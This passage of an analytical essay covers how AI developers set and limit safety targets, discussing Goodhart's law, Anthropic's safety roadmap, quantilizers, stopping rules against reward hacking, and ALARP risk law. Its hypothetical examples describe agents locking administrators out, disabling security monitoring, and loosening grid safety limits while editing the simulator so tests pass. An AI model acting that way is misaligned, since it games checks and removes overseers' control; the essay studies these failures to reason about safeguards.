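The argument assumes that employees will do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, out of interest or professional pride. If the team would never search for unknown failures, cutting the jailbreak bonus would gain the company nothing. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the tasks between people. One team could work on known jailbreaks for a strong bonus, while another searches for new failures on a fixed salary.

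A Canadian reform provides evidence of this effect. In 1999, Quebec let doctors who had been paid per service switch to a daily rate plus a smaller fee for each service. Dumont and colleagues (2008) found that those who switched billed for about 6% fewer services, spent about 4% longer on each one, and spent about 8% more time on teaching and administration, which the old system had not paid for. Doctors chose whether to switch, so those who wanted to teach more may have been more likely to switch, although the researchers tried to account for this.

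The danger of a holistic target is that a developer publishes six goals while its managers promote people on the basis of two. The target then works like a pair of metrics, with all the problems of Goodhart's law.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's published Frontier Safety Roadmap is a working set of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. As of 19 October 2026, it lists the following goals (Anthropic, 2026).

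| Area | Goal | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Make a strong majority of the improvements on a list of key security measures | 1 July 2027 |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy | Publish a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
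| Policy | Publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Alignment | No dated goal | |

The roadmap has no formula for combining these goals, and Anthropic weighs them when they need the same staff. In May 2026, for example, it postponed part of a study of extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September so that people could work on general security improvements, which it expected to do more good.

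Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, describes the goals as public aims that Anthropic will grade openly rather than hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will advance work that needs several departments and may conflict with commercial priorities. Holmström and Milgrom's result offers some support for avoiding hard commitments, because a severe penalty for missing a published date would draw staff away from safety work that has no date.

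In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal, since concluded, of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who find ways around Anthropic's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the method was to work on the classifiers that screen conversations, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It said in advance that it would test success with a report assessing whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

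Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired eight questions from the bounty with three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

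This result is unusually easy to check for a goal that rests on judgment. Anthropic fixed the comparison group and the deadline before it started, and it finished almost three months early. But the goal also included chemical weapons, and the reported comparison covered only biological ones. Comparing the system with the best submission for each pair tests how strong its attacks are, but not whether it finds as many different kinds of attack as hundreds of people would. The 24 pairs also reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 separate tests. Anthropic hasn't explained how it scored the submissions, although it plans to publish more. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They still think the roadmap is valuable, because outsiders can see what Anthropic is trying to do and how realistic its plans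 are.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. The goal was to check a sample of training data for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude models to behave, and to test its alignment assessments thoroughly. Anthropic reported that it had done most of the work but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and that it was reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective. It will still update the public constitution within 90 days of releasing a model trained on a new version.

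Alignment is arguably the hardest of the four areas to measure, and it is now the only one without a target date for a goal. We would expect this from the multitask argument, since a goal with a clear endpoint is easier to defend in a public list. But one retired goal is weak evidence, and Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment before release.

### Lists that keep growing

After an accident, it is easy to argue for a new check but very hard to argue for removing an old one. Nobody is blamed for an unnecessary form, but a manager who removes a check will be in trouble if something then goes wrong. In *Safety clutter* (2018), Rae and colleagues describe how organisations build up safety work that doesn't make operations safer. They found that people do this by duplicating existing activities, extending precautions to situations that don't need them, or specifying them in more detail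 than the job requires. Clutter takes up time and teaches workers that safety procedures are mostly for show.

If a system must meet a minimum standard on every item, a longer list also blocks more safe systems. Suppose each check wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, and the errors are independent. The chance that a safe system passes ten checks is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the developer blocks about 40% of its safe systems. To block only 5% overall, the developer needs each check to wrongly fail no more than about 0.5% of safe systems.

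The later checks also achieve less. Suppose each one catches half of the unsafe systems that reach it. Five checks catch about 97% of unsafe systems and wrongly block 23% of safe ones. Ten checks catch another 3% of unsafe systems and block another 17% of safe ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a single unsafe system could kill thousands of people, but the developer should make it knowingly. In reality, checks often share blind spots. Their false alarms then overlap, so they block fewer safe systems, but the extra checks also catch fewer unsafe ones.

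Staff who keep seeing safe systems fail will start to rerun the checks. If they are allowed to run each check up to three times and count any pass, an unsafe system that fails a check half the time will have an 87.5% chance of passing it instead of 50%. Every check is then weaker than before, even though the longer list looks stricter.

In November 2026, OpenAI described the safeguards it had added after the Hugging Face incident: training without live internet access, several layers of isolation, monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slow down releases. They seem justified, since the incident had exposed a real gap, but unnecessary safeguards could remain in place unless someone later checks which ones still catch problems.

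AI developers sometimes remove checks or risks from their safety work. Anthropic stopped its routine review of training data because the review found nothing that existing processes had missed, and a later rerun on a sample also found nothing. Developers ought to remove checks this way, with one reservation. Anthropic designed the review to find serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result could also mean that Claude is bad at spotting them. Planting a few known faults in the data would show which explanation is right. By contrast, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its framework without explaining why.

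### Weighing that permits anything

Overall judgment can fail in the opposite way, by approving every model the company wants to release. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one on each of four goals, independently. It will be worse on all four only one time in 16. Otherwise, someone who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can justify the release by giving the most weight to a goal that improved. With ten goals, the model will be worse on all of them only about one time in a thousand. Adding goals therefore makes a release easier to justify under loose judgment, although it would make the release harder to justify if the model had to meet a minimum standard on every goal.

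Zvi Mowshowitz makes this kind of complaint about Anthropic's current policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions set fixed levels of protection. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes. He thinks a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough to it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's 2025 rules, which do not state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

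Fixed rules don't remove the problem. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. Its judgment had moved from deciding what to do to measuring the model, where outsiders could see even less of it.

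Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the company's discretion. Its regular risk reports, such as the one from August 2026, must explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. These rules make a bad argument more embarrassing for the company, but they don't define what makes an argument bad.

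Outsiders can learn most from past decisions. If the people in charge can't name a release that their weighing delayed or stopped, the process has probably had no effect. OpenAI can point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in 2026. Outsiders can also compare the reasons a company gives for successive releases. A company that stresses privacy when privacy has improved, and usefulness when privacy has got worse, is choosing its weights to justify the release. It could prevent this by writing down, before testing begins, which losses would stop the release however much the model had improved elsewhere.

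## Keeping the pursuit of a target within bounds

A developer that decides in advance which losses would stop a release also needs limits on the work leading up to the release decision, including how hard a team trains a model against a safety score, how many more tests it runs and how much it spends on the next safeguard. Computer scientists have proposed limits of this kind for AI systems that pursue a goal, and British courts have applied one to employers since 1949.

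### Good enough by a stated standard

Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1956 as the way people and animals choose when they can't compare every option. They look at the options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (2016) describes how psychologists later used the idea to distinguish satisficers from maximisers, who search extensively for the best choice.

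Suppose a developer plans to release the first version of a model that refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests and at most 2% of harmless ones. If one version in 20 meets that standard, the developer will test about 20 on average. Once one passes, the developer has no reason to test a thousand more in search of a higher score.

Developers can build a similar limit into training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes ways to cap a model's reward or slow its growth at high values, so that the model gains little by continuing to raise one exploitable measure.

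Satisficing fails if the standard keeps moving. Simon expected people to raise their standards when good options were easy to find and lower them when good options were scarce. A safety team that easily meets a 95% target this year may get a 97% target next year and a 99% target the year after, with no set point at which the increases stop.

### The certainty problem

An AI agent can also pursue a modest goal without limit if it is told to make sure it reaches that goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to make sure that a backup of the company's files exists. The agent makes a copy and is 99% sure that the copy works. A second copy on another server might raise that to 99.99%. Taking away the administrators' power to delete files would raise it further. If the agent's score is the probability of success, each step improves the score, and the probability never quite reaches 100%.

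Telling the agent that 99% is enough lets it stop after the first copy, but doesn't make it prefer that plan to locking out the administrators, which also meets the target. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI, notes a related objection. A satisficing agent, which aims only for a good enough result, might build a second agent that maximises, because that is a very effective way to reach the required level. A developer does much the same when it sets itself a reasonable target for blocked attacks and then hires a contractor who earns a bonus for every extra attack blocked.

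In ordinary testing, raising confidence takes less extra testing than the backup example suggests. It takes 3,000 trials without a failure to have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, about 4,600 for 99% confidence, and about 9,200 for 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.99% cuts the remaining doubt a hundredfold but only doubles the number of trials. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

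The cost of testing has no limit when the doubt is about the test itself. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its trials are uninformative about real use, no number of clean trials will make it 99% confident. A rule that requires 99% confidence will then keep the team testing forever, although the money would be better spent on finding out whether the test is realistic. The developer should therefore state the confidence it wants and which doubts more trials can reduce.

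### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, using the same weights.

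Suppose a company asks an AI system to cut its computing bill. Its engineers would usually suggest steps such as deleting unused files or renegotiating a contract. The largest saving might come from switching off the security monitoring, and a system that maximises savings would then do that. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses from the top 1% of what engineers would propose, ranked by savings. It could switch off the monitoring only if engineers sometimes propose that, and even then only with limited probability.

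The limit follows from how the quantilizer chooses. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the best fraction *q* can make the remaining actions at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the hidden cost of each action and is never negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

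A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the top 1% it chooses from.

A smaller *q* gives better scores but a weaker limit. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution.

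| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in *q* adds less to the score than the one before and multiplies the worst-case risk by ten. A developer that can put a value on both the score and the risk therefore has a reason to stop cutting *q* at some point.

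A contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. But developers already use a method with the same limit, in which a model generates *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n*, so its chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its ordinary probability. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore raises the expected harm at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. This helps only if the model's ordinary answers are safe.

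### What the quantilizer's limit assumes

Calculating the limit on the chance of disaster requires knowing how often ordinary behaviour leads to disaster. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, as the arithmetic of clean tests showed. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the limit for *q* = 0.01 is one in 100.

The score also has to err in one direction. In Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the score overstates the value of ordinary behaviour by at most *k* on average and never understates any action by more than *c*. Then

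expected true value ≥ expected score − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the score never understates an action's value, *c* is zero and the possible loss is *k*/*q*, which is Taylor's result. But if *k* is 0, *c* is 1 and *q* is 0.01, the possible loss is 99 points, even though the score is right on average. This could happen if 99% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 point, while the top-scoring 1% each have a hidden cost of 99. The benefits and costs cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but the quantilizer picks only from the costly group. Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guaranteed limit on the loss.

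The limit also applies only to a single choice. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Choosing a plan one step at a time is worse still, so it is safer to choose among complete plans. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, and people carry out that sequence one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely. The whole sequence can then become 100³, or a million, times as likely, so the limit no longer rules out a disaster that is certain to happen.

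Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score depended on how far to the right it was, so a system that maximised the score parked on the right-hand hill instead. The quantilizers, which learned from recorded human play, came closer to the real goal than the maximisers did in all three games. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at making a one-legged figure hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. These results suggest that developers will find it hard to improve on ordinary good practice.

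Quantilizers also pick at random from a group of plans, so they may pick an unsafe one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an attempt to avoid maximisation without a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. An agent without one could still use explicit safety checks, rather than chance, to choose among the plans that are good enough. But someone would have to write those checks, and they could be as incomplete as the original score.

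### Stopping before the score becomes misleading

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score usually rose before it fell, so a developer could try to stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tests how often this turning point appears and derives a rule for stopping before it.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments in many small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. Each world had a true reward and several imperfect versions of it. The researchers optimised the imperfect versions with increasing force and recorded what happened to the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below an earlier peak. These worlds are too small to establish how often this would happen with large language models, but the result is evidence against treating a decline as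 inevitable.

The explanation is geometric, with each possible way of behaving represented as a point in a room with flat walls. The agent walks in the direction that raises its score, and it also gets closer to the true goal as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's. When it reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the score, which may lead away from the goal.

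The stopping rule uses the fact that the score rises more slowly after the agent hits a wall. Let θ be the largest angle by which the score's direction could differ from that of the true goal. The developer should stop when the gain in score per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum possible value. A developer who trusts the score less sets a larger θ and so has to stop earlier. The threshold is 17% of the maximum when θ is 10 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees.

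In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops optimization as soon as results could start to get worse for any goal within the angle. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If the developer assumes too small an angle, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

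Later work has tried to find the turning point by measurement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies methods that generate several answers and choose one by its score. It proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. This makes the peak much easier to find. If picking the best of 50 answers gives a higher true reward than picking the best of 20 or 100, the peak must lie between 20 and 100. But the developer needs some measurements of the true reward to make that comparison.

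*EvalStop* (2026) applies the same idea to training. It checks scores on separate evaluations during a run, stops the run after the scores decline several times in a row, and keeps the best earlier version. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but those runs were simulations modelled partly on Gao and colleagues' experiments with overoptimised reward models, and real training may be less regular.

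Developers can't wait for the main score to level off instead of running such evaluations because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, real performance may already be falling by then. The paper also warns that a budget limits only the quantity it measures. For example, a team allowed only ten changes to its model's instructions can still change the model's behaviour drastically with one sentence.

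Another approach is to train a model against many possible scores at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with a set of scores that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so the model gains less by exploiting the flaws of any one. The set still has to include a score that closely reflects what the developer wants.

All of these methods work best when somebody can check the real result. Developers can pay experts to judge whether a model's answers have become less useful, and stop training when they have, but they can't measure whether the true probability of a catastrophe is rising. The fixed limit on optimisation that Maier and colleagues want doesn't depend on such measurements, but if nobody knows where the turning point is, developers may set the limit too late or much too early.

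### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most explicit mathematical case for limiting capability. A consequentialist objective rewards an AI system for outcomes, such as curing a disease, rather than for the actions themselves. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed objective of this kind will cause a catastrophe.

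One of its examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on having few power cuts and passing regular simulations. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of cuts, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The figures improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An agent that made random changes to the code would have been much safer, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

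In the model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome but can give the agent only an approximation. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the plan that maximises the approximation. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best that a plan can achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, such as one that makes a robot fall over and lie still. The "primordial value" comes from expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's. The researchers expect it to be far lower, because a powerful agent would rearrange the world to suit that goal. A catastrophe is any result below a safety level set between the two baselines.

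Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much the designer must tell the agent to stay above that level:

information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *K*.

Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, and *K* measures how hard it would be to reach the safety level by luck. When *p* is small, any one good outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to describe enough alternatives to cover whatever turns out to be possible.

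The theorem depends on strong conditions:

- The agent finds the best possible plan for its objective.
- The designer fixes the objective beforehand and never corrects it.
- The outcomes that are attainable reveal nothing about which outcomes the designer prefers.
- Learning that one outcome is good or bad reveals nothing about any other.

The last condition is the least realistic, because people who know that a blackout in one city is bad don't need to learn it again for the next. The paper partly relaxes the condition by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The same minimum applies if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

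The minimum amount of information the designer must supply depends on numbers nobody knows. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one in 1,000 is safe, the agent must end up with a safe one 99% of the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. *K* is then about 9.8 bits, and the designer must supply about 9.8 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of times that much. But picking out some safe outcome takes far less information than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem shows how competence could lead to catastrophe, but not how likely that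 is for real systems.

The paper also has a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". However little the designer can communicate, there is some objective and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed plans sometimes turn out better than others.

This supports limiting capability in principle, but the theorem proves only that a suitable limit exists. It doesn't show where a developer should set it, or that anyone can find it. The theorem's limit also applies to how hard an agent pursues one objective, whereas OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit is meant to capture general ability. A very able model that stays close to ordinary behaviour could stay within the theorem's limit, while a weaker one that relentlessly pursues a bad objective might exceed it.

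Marklund and colleagues think a developer may get more value from an AI system by updating its objective as it works than by limiting what it can do. They also point out that companies often stop training a model early and then deploy it unchanged, so the deployed model may not be optimising any objective. They leave for future work the question of whether such a model can still behave as if it were.

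### As low as reasonably practicable

Employers also need to know when they have done enough, and the English courts answered this in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the state-owned coal board argued that it couldn't afford to support every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". An owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a measure only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion for the roadway that collapsed.

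Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that engineers call ALARP. An accused employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The European Commission took Britain to court over the phrase, arguing that European law required employers to ensure safety without this qualification, but it lost in 2007.

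In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divided risks into three bands according to a person's yearly chance of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, except in extraordinary circumstances |
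| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep the risk low; the HSE does not usually ask for more |

The figures are guidelines, and even in the lowest band, employers still have a legal duty to make cheap improvements. Employers usually meet the duty by following established good practice and do the full calculation only for unusual or complicated hazards.

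An example in the HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis shows how the calculation works. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The plant will run for 25 years. At the values the HSE used then, including £1,336,800 for each death, preventing the explosion is worth

£6,684 + £2,072 + £512 + £15 = £9,283.

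An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any measure that cost more than this. Under ALARP, an employer can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly higher than its benefit. The HSE has no fixed formula for how much higher, but it considers a factor above 10 unlikely here. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to buy a £50,000 safety valve that eliminated the risk, but it could refuse to rebuild the plant for £5 million.

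ALARP therefore gives a total-risk target a limit it otherwise lacks, the point where the next safeguard would be too burdensome. It also deliberately errs on the side of safety. An AI developer could apply the same test to extra monitoring or a longer delay before release.

The test is only as reliable as the estimate of the risk. If the explosion were 100 times as likely as the company believed, the company might have to spend £9.3 million and could no longer rule out rebuilding the plant. Chemical engineers can draw on decades of records of leaks and failed valves, but AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. They also have fewer established good practices to fall back on.

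With extreme harms, the limit can disappear. At £1,336,800 per death, the lives of 8 billion people are worth about £10.7 quadrillion. Reducing the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth about £10.7 billion a year, or £107 billion with a disproportion factor of 10. Almost no safety measure would be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would again have no effective limit on its pursuit of the target, and how much it spends would depend on a guess.

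The bands don't solve this problem, because they concern the risk to one person. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone puts each person at the same risk as thousands of separate accidents that together kill one person in 10,000 each year. For the public, that risk is on the line between tolerable and unacceptable. The HSE recognised the difference between one large accident and many small ones, and suggested a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, above which it would regard the risk of an accident killing 50 people or more as intolerable.

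### Whether ALARA made nuclear power too expensive

Radiation protection has a similar rule, ALARA, which stands for "as low as reasonably achievable". It goes with the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, causes a proportional risk of cancer. On that assumption, reducing a dose further always brings some benefit, so the rule's only guidance on when to stop is the word "reasonably".

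Jack Devanney, an engineer, argued in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that it fails to do so. The writer Jason Crawford explained in a review of the book that nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors if regulators consider a precaution reasonable whenever the industry can afford it. Suppose a new design cuts the cost of a power station by $500 million. The operator can now afford $500 million more in precautions, so those become reasonable and the saving disappears.

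Defenders reply that ALARA has always allowed for cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition refers to the economics of an improvement as well as its benefits. In 1995, the commission valued each person-rem avoided (one rem of radiation dose to one person) at $2,000. If the workers at a plant receive 100 person-rem a year in total, eliminating their exposure would be worth $200,000 a year. A sum that size can't explain cost overruns of billions of dollars. Many of the most expensive parts of a reactor, such as its containment building and emergency cooling, exist to prevent or contain accidents, and other rules govern them.

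The history of nuclear construction costs mostly supports ALARA's defenders. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulations explained only part of that increase. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which also follows international radiation standards. If ALARA made costs rise without limit wherever it applied, they should have risen in South Korea too.

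Safety regulation in general may still have raised costs, because supervisors and engineers spend some of their time meeting safety requirements, and the indirect costs may include that time. An official dollar value also doesn't guarantee that inspectors and managers stop when they reach it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider its reliance on both ALARA and the assumption about small doses. ALARA itself was probably not the main reason that American reactors became so expensive, but Devanney and Crawford identified a flaw in any rule that equates "reasonable" with "affordable".

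British guidance avoids that flaw on paper, because an employer's ability to pay doesn't count in the ALARP calculation. The value of a precaution depends on the harm it prevents, so the operator of a cheaper power station doesn't have to spend the savings on more precautions. AI developers should copy this part of the rule. If a company defines reasonable safety spending as a share of revenue, it will have to add safeguards that make little difference when revenue is high, and it can skip ones that matter when revenue is low.

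### Where a company differs from an optimising agent

Some of the results about agents also apply to companies, because they concern selection, whoever or whatever does it. A manager who picks the best of 100 proposals by a flawed score can raise the expected hidden harm up to a hundredfold, just as a program can. A company also needs a reserved test to know when to stop, as a training run does.

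The catastrophe theorem carries over less well to a company, because it concerns an agent that follows one fixed objective and always finds the best plan. A company's directors can change its objective when they see what it leads to, and its staff overlook most of the extreme plans that would satisfy it. Both groups also have ordinary human knowledge that the theorem's agent lacks. For example, an engineer knows without written instructions that editing the grid simulator is a bad way to pass a safety test.

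Staff also disagree with one another, which single-agent models leave out. Manheim describes a committee whose members have different and perhaps incompatible goals, so no metric can serve them all. Disagreement can restrain the pursuit of a target, because a plan that would be disastrous for privacy or security has to get past the people who care about them. But it can also make a stopping rule useless. Manheim notes that managers who can apply a metric selectively may use it to justify decisions they made for other reasons. If the standard is 95%, a program would stop at 93%, but a committee can find grounds for an exception.

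Unlike the agent in the backup example, companies are limited by budgets. A safety team whose money runs out in March can't keep testing until it reaches 99.9999% certainty. But the budget stops the work at a point unrelated to the remaining risk. Budgets can also cause waste, because a department that expects to lose any money left at the end of the year will find something to spend it on, including tests that nobody needs.

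Competition can bring maximisation back even when no company practises it. Suppose ten developers each choose an ordinary plan, and the one with the fastest plan wins most of the customers. Competition has then selected the fastest of ten plans. By the same reasoning as for a model's answers, that plan can have up to ten times the expected hidden harm of an ordinary one, even though every developer settled for a plan that was good enough. Preventing this would take a limit that binds all ten developers, such as the legal duty that British employers share, rather than a stopping rule inside one company.

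## Setting the level that counts as safe enough

Whoever writes a limit for AI developers, whether a regulator or one company's board, has to decide how much harm is too much. Testers can't apply that decision directly, because they measure what a model can do and not how many people it will hurt. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

1. Name the harm, including where it might happen and over what period.
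2. State how likely and how severe it may be. This is the risk threshold.
3. Model the path from the AI model's abilities to the harm.
4. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. This is the capability threshold.
5. Add a margin for mistakes in the first four steps.

How much risk a numerical limit allows depends on how the risks are grouped and what period the limit covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three causes: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million, close to the earlier total of 90. If an AI developer divides cyberattacks into ten scenarios and allows each one the risk it used to allow for all of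 them together, it allows ten times as much risk in total. The period matters because a limit on harm within 12 months of release would leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

### Why decide by capability

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies write down risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. People care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for advanced AI. Developers can test for capability, although it is only a rough guide to harm because it leaves out how many attackers there are and how well their targets are defended. The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is a weaker guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. Even for that purpose, a fixed cut-off can go out of date.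 The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for such models had 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the cut-off might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Companies that decide by capability still have reasons to state a tolerable risk. Stating one helps keep their rules consistent. A company that sets its thresholds by instinct might accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of disaster under its biology rule and a 1 in 100,000 chance under its cyber rule without noticing. A company with a finished model also has a strong incentive to call its risk acceptable, which is harder if it stated the acceptable level beforehand. Finally, a stated risk leaves developers free to look for cheaper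 safeguards, because it specifies the result and not the method.

Koessler and colleagues also discuss four objections. AI has caused few large accidents, so risk estimates depend on models and expert judgment. A general-purpose model has countless effects, and its developer can't be responsible for all of them, so whoever writes the rule has to specify which ones count. Choosing a level means putting a value on human lives, though companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model. Finally, a company that must show that risk is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates, or the company could ask different experts about different stages of an attack, so that no one person controls the result.

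Using risk only to set capability thresholds weakens that last incentive if the company estimates risk before it knows which model the estimates will hold back. This approach doesn't solve the lack of data. A capability threshold is no more reliable than the risk estimate behind it, but it seems more reliable because testers can measure fairly precisely whether a model has crossed it.

### A limit on cyberattacks

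Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.01 extra successful attacks a year on power grids because of one AI model, or one extra attack per century. Security agencies think that capable groups with access to the model make about 20 attempts a year. If that number stays the same, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most

0.01 / 20 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points.

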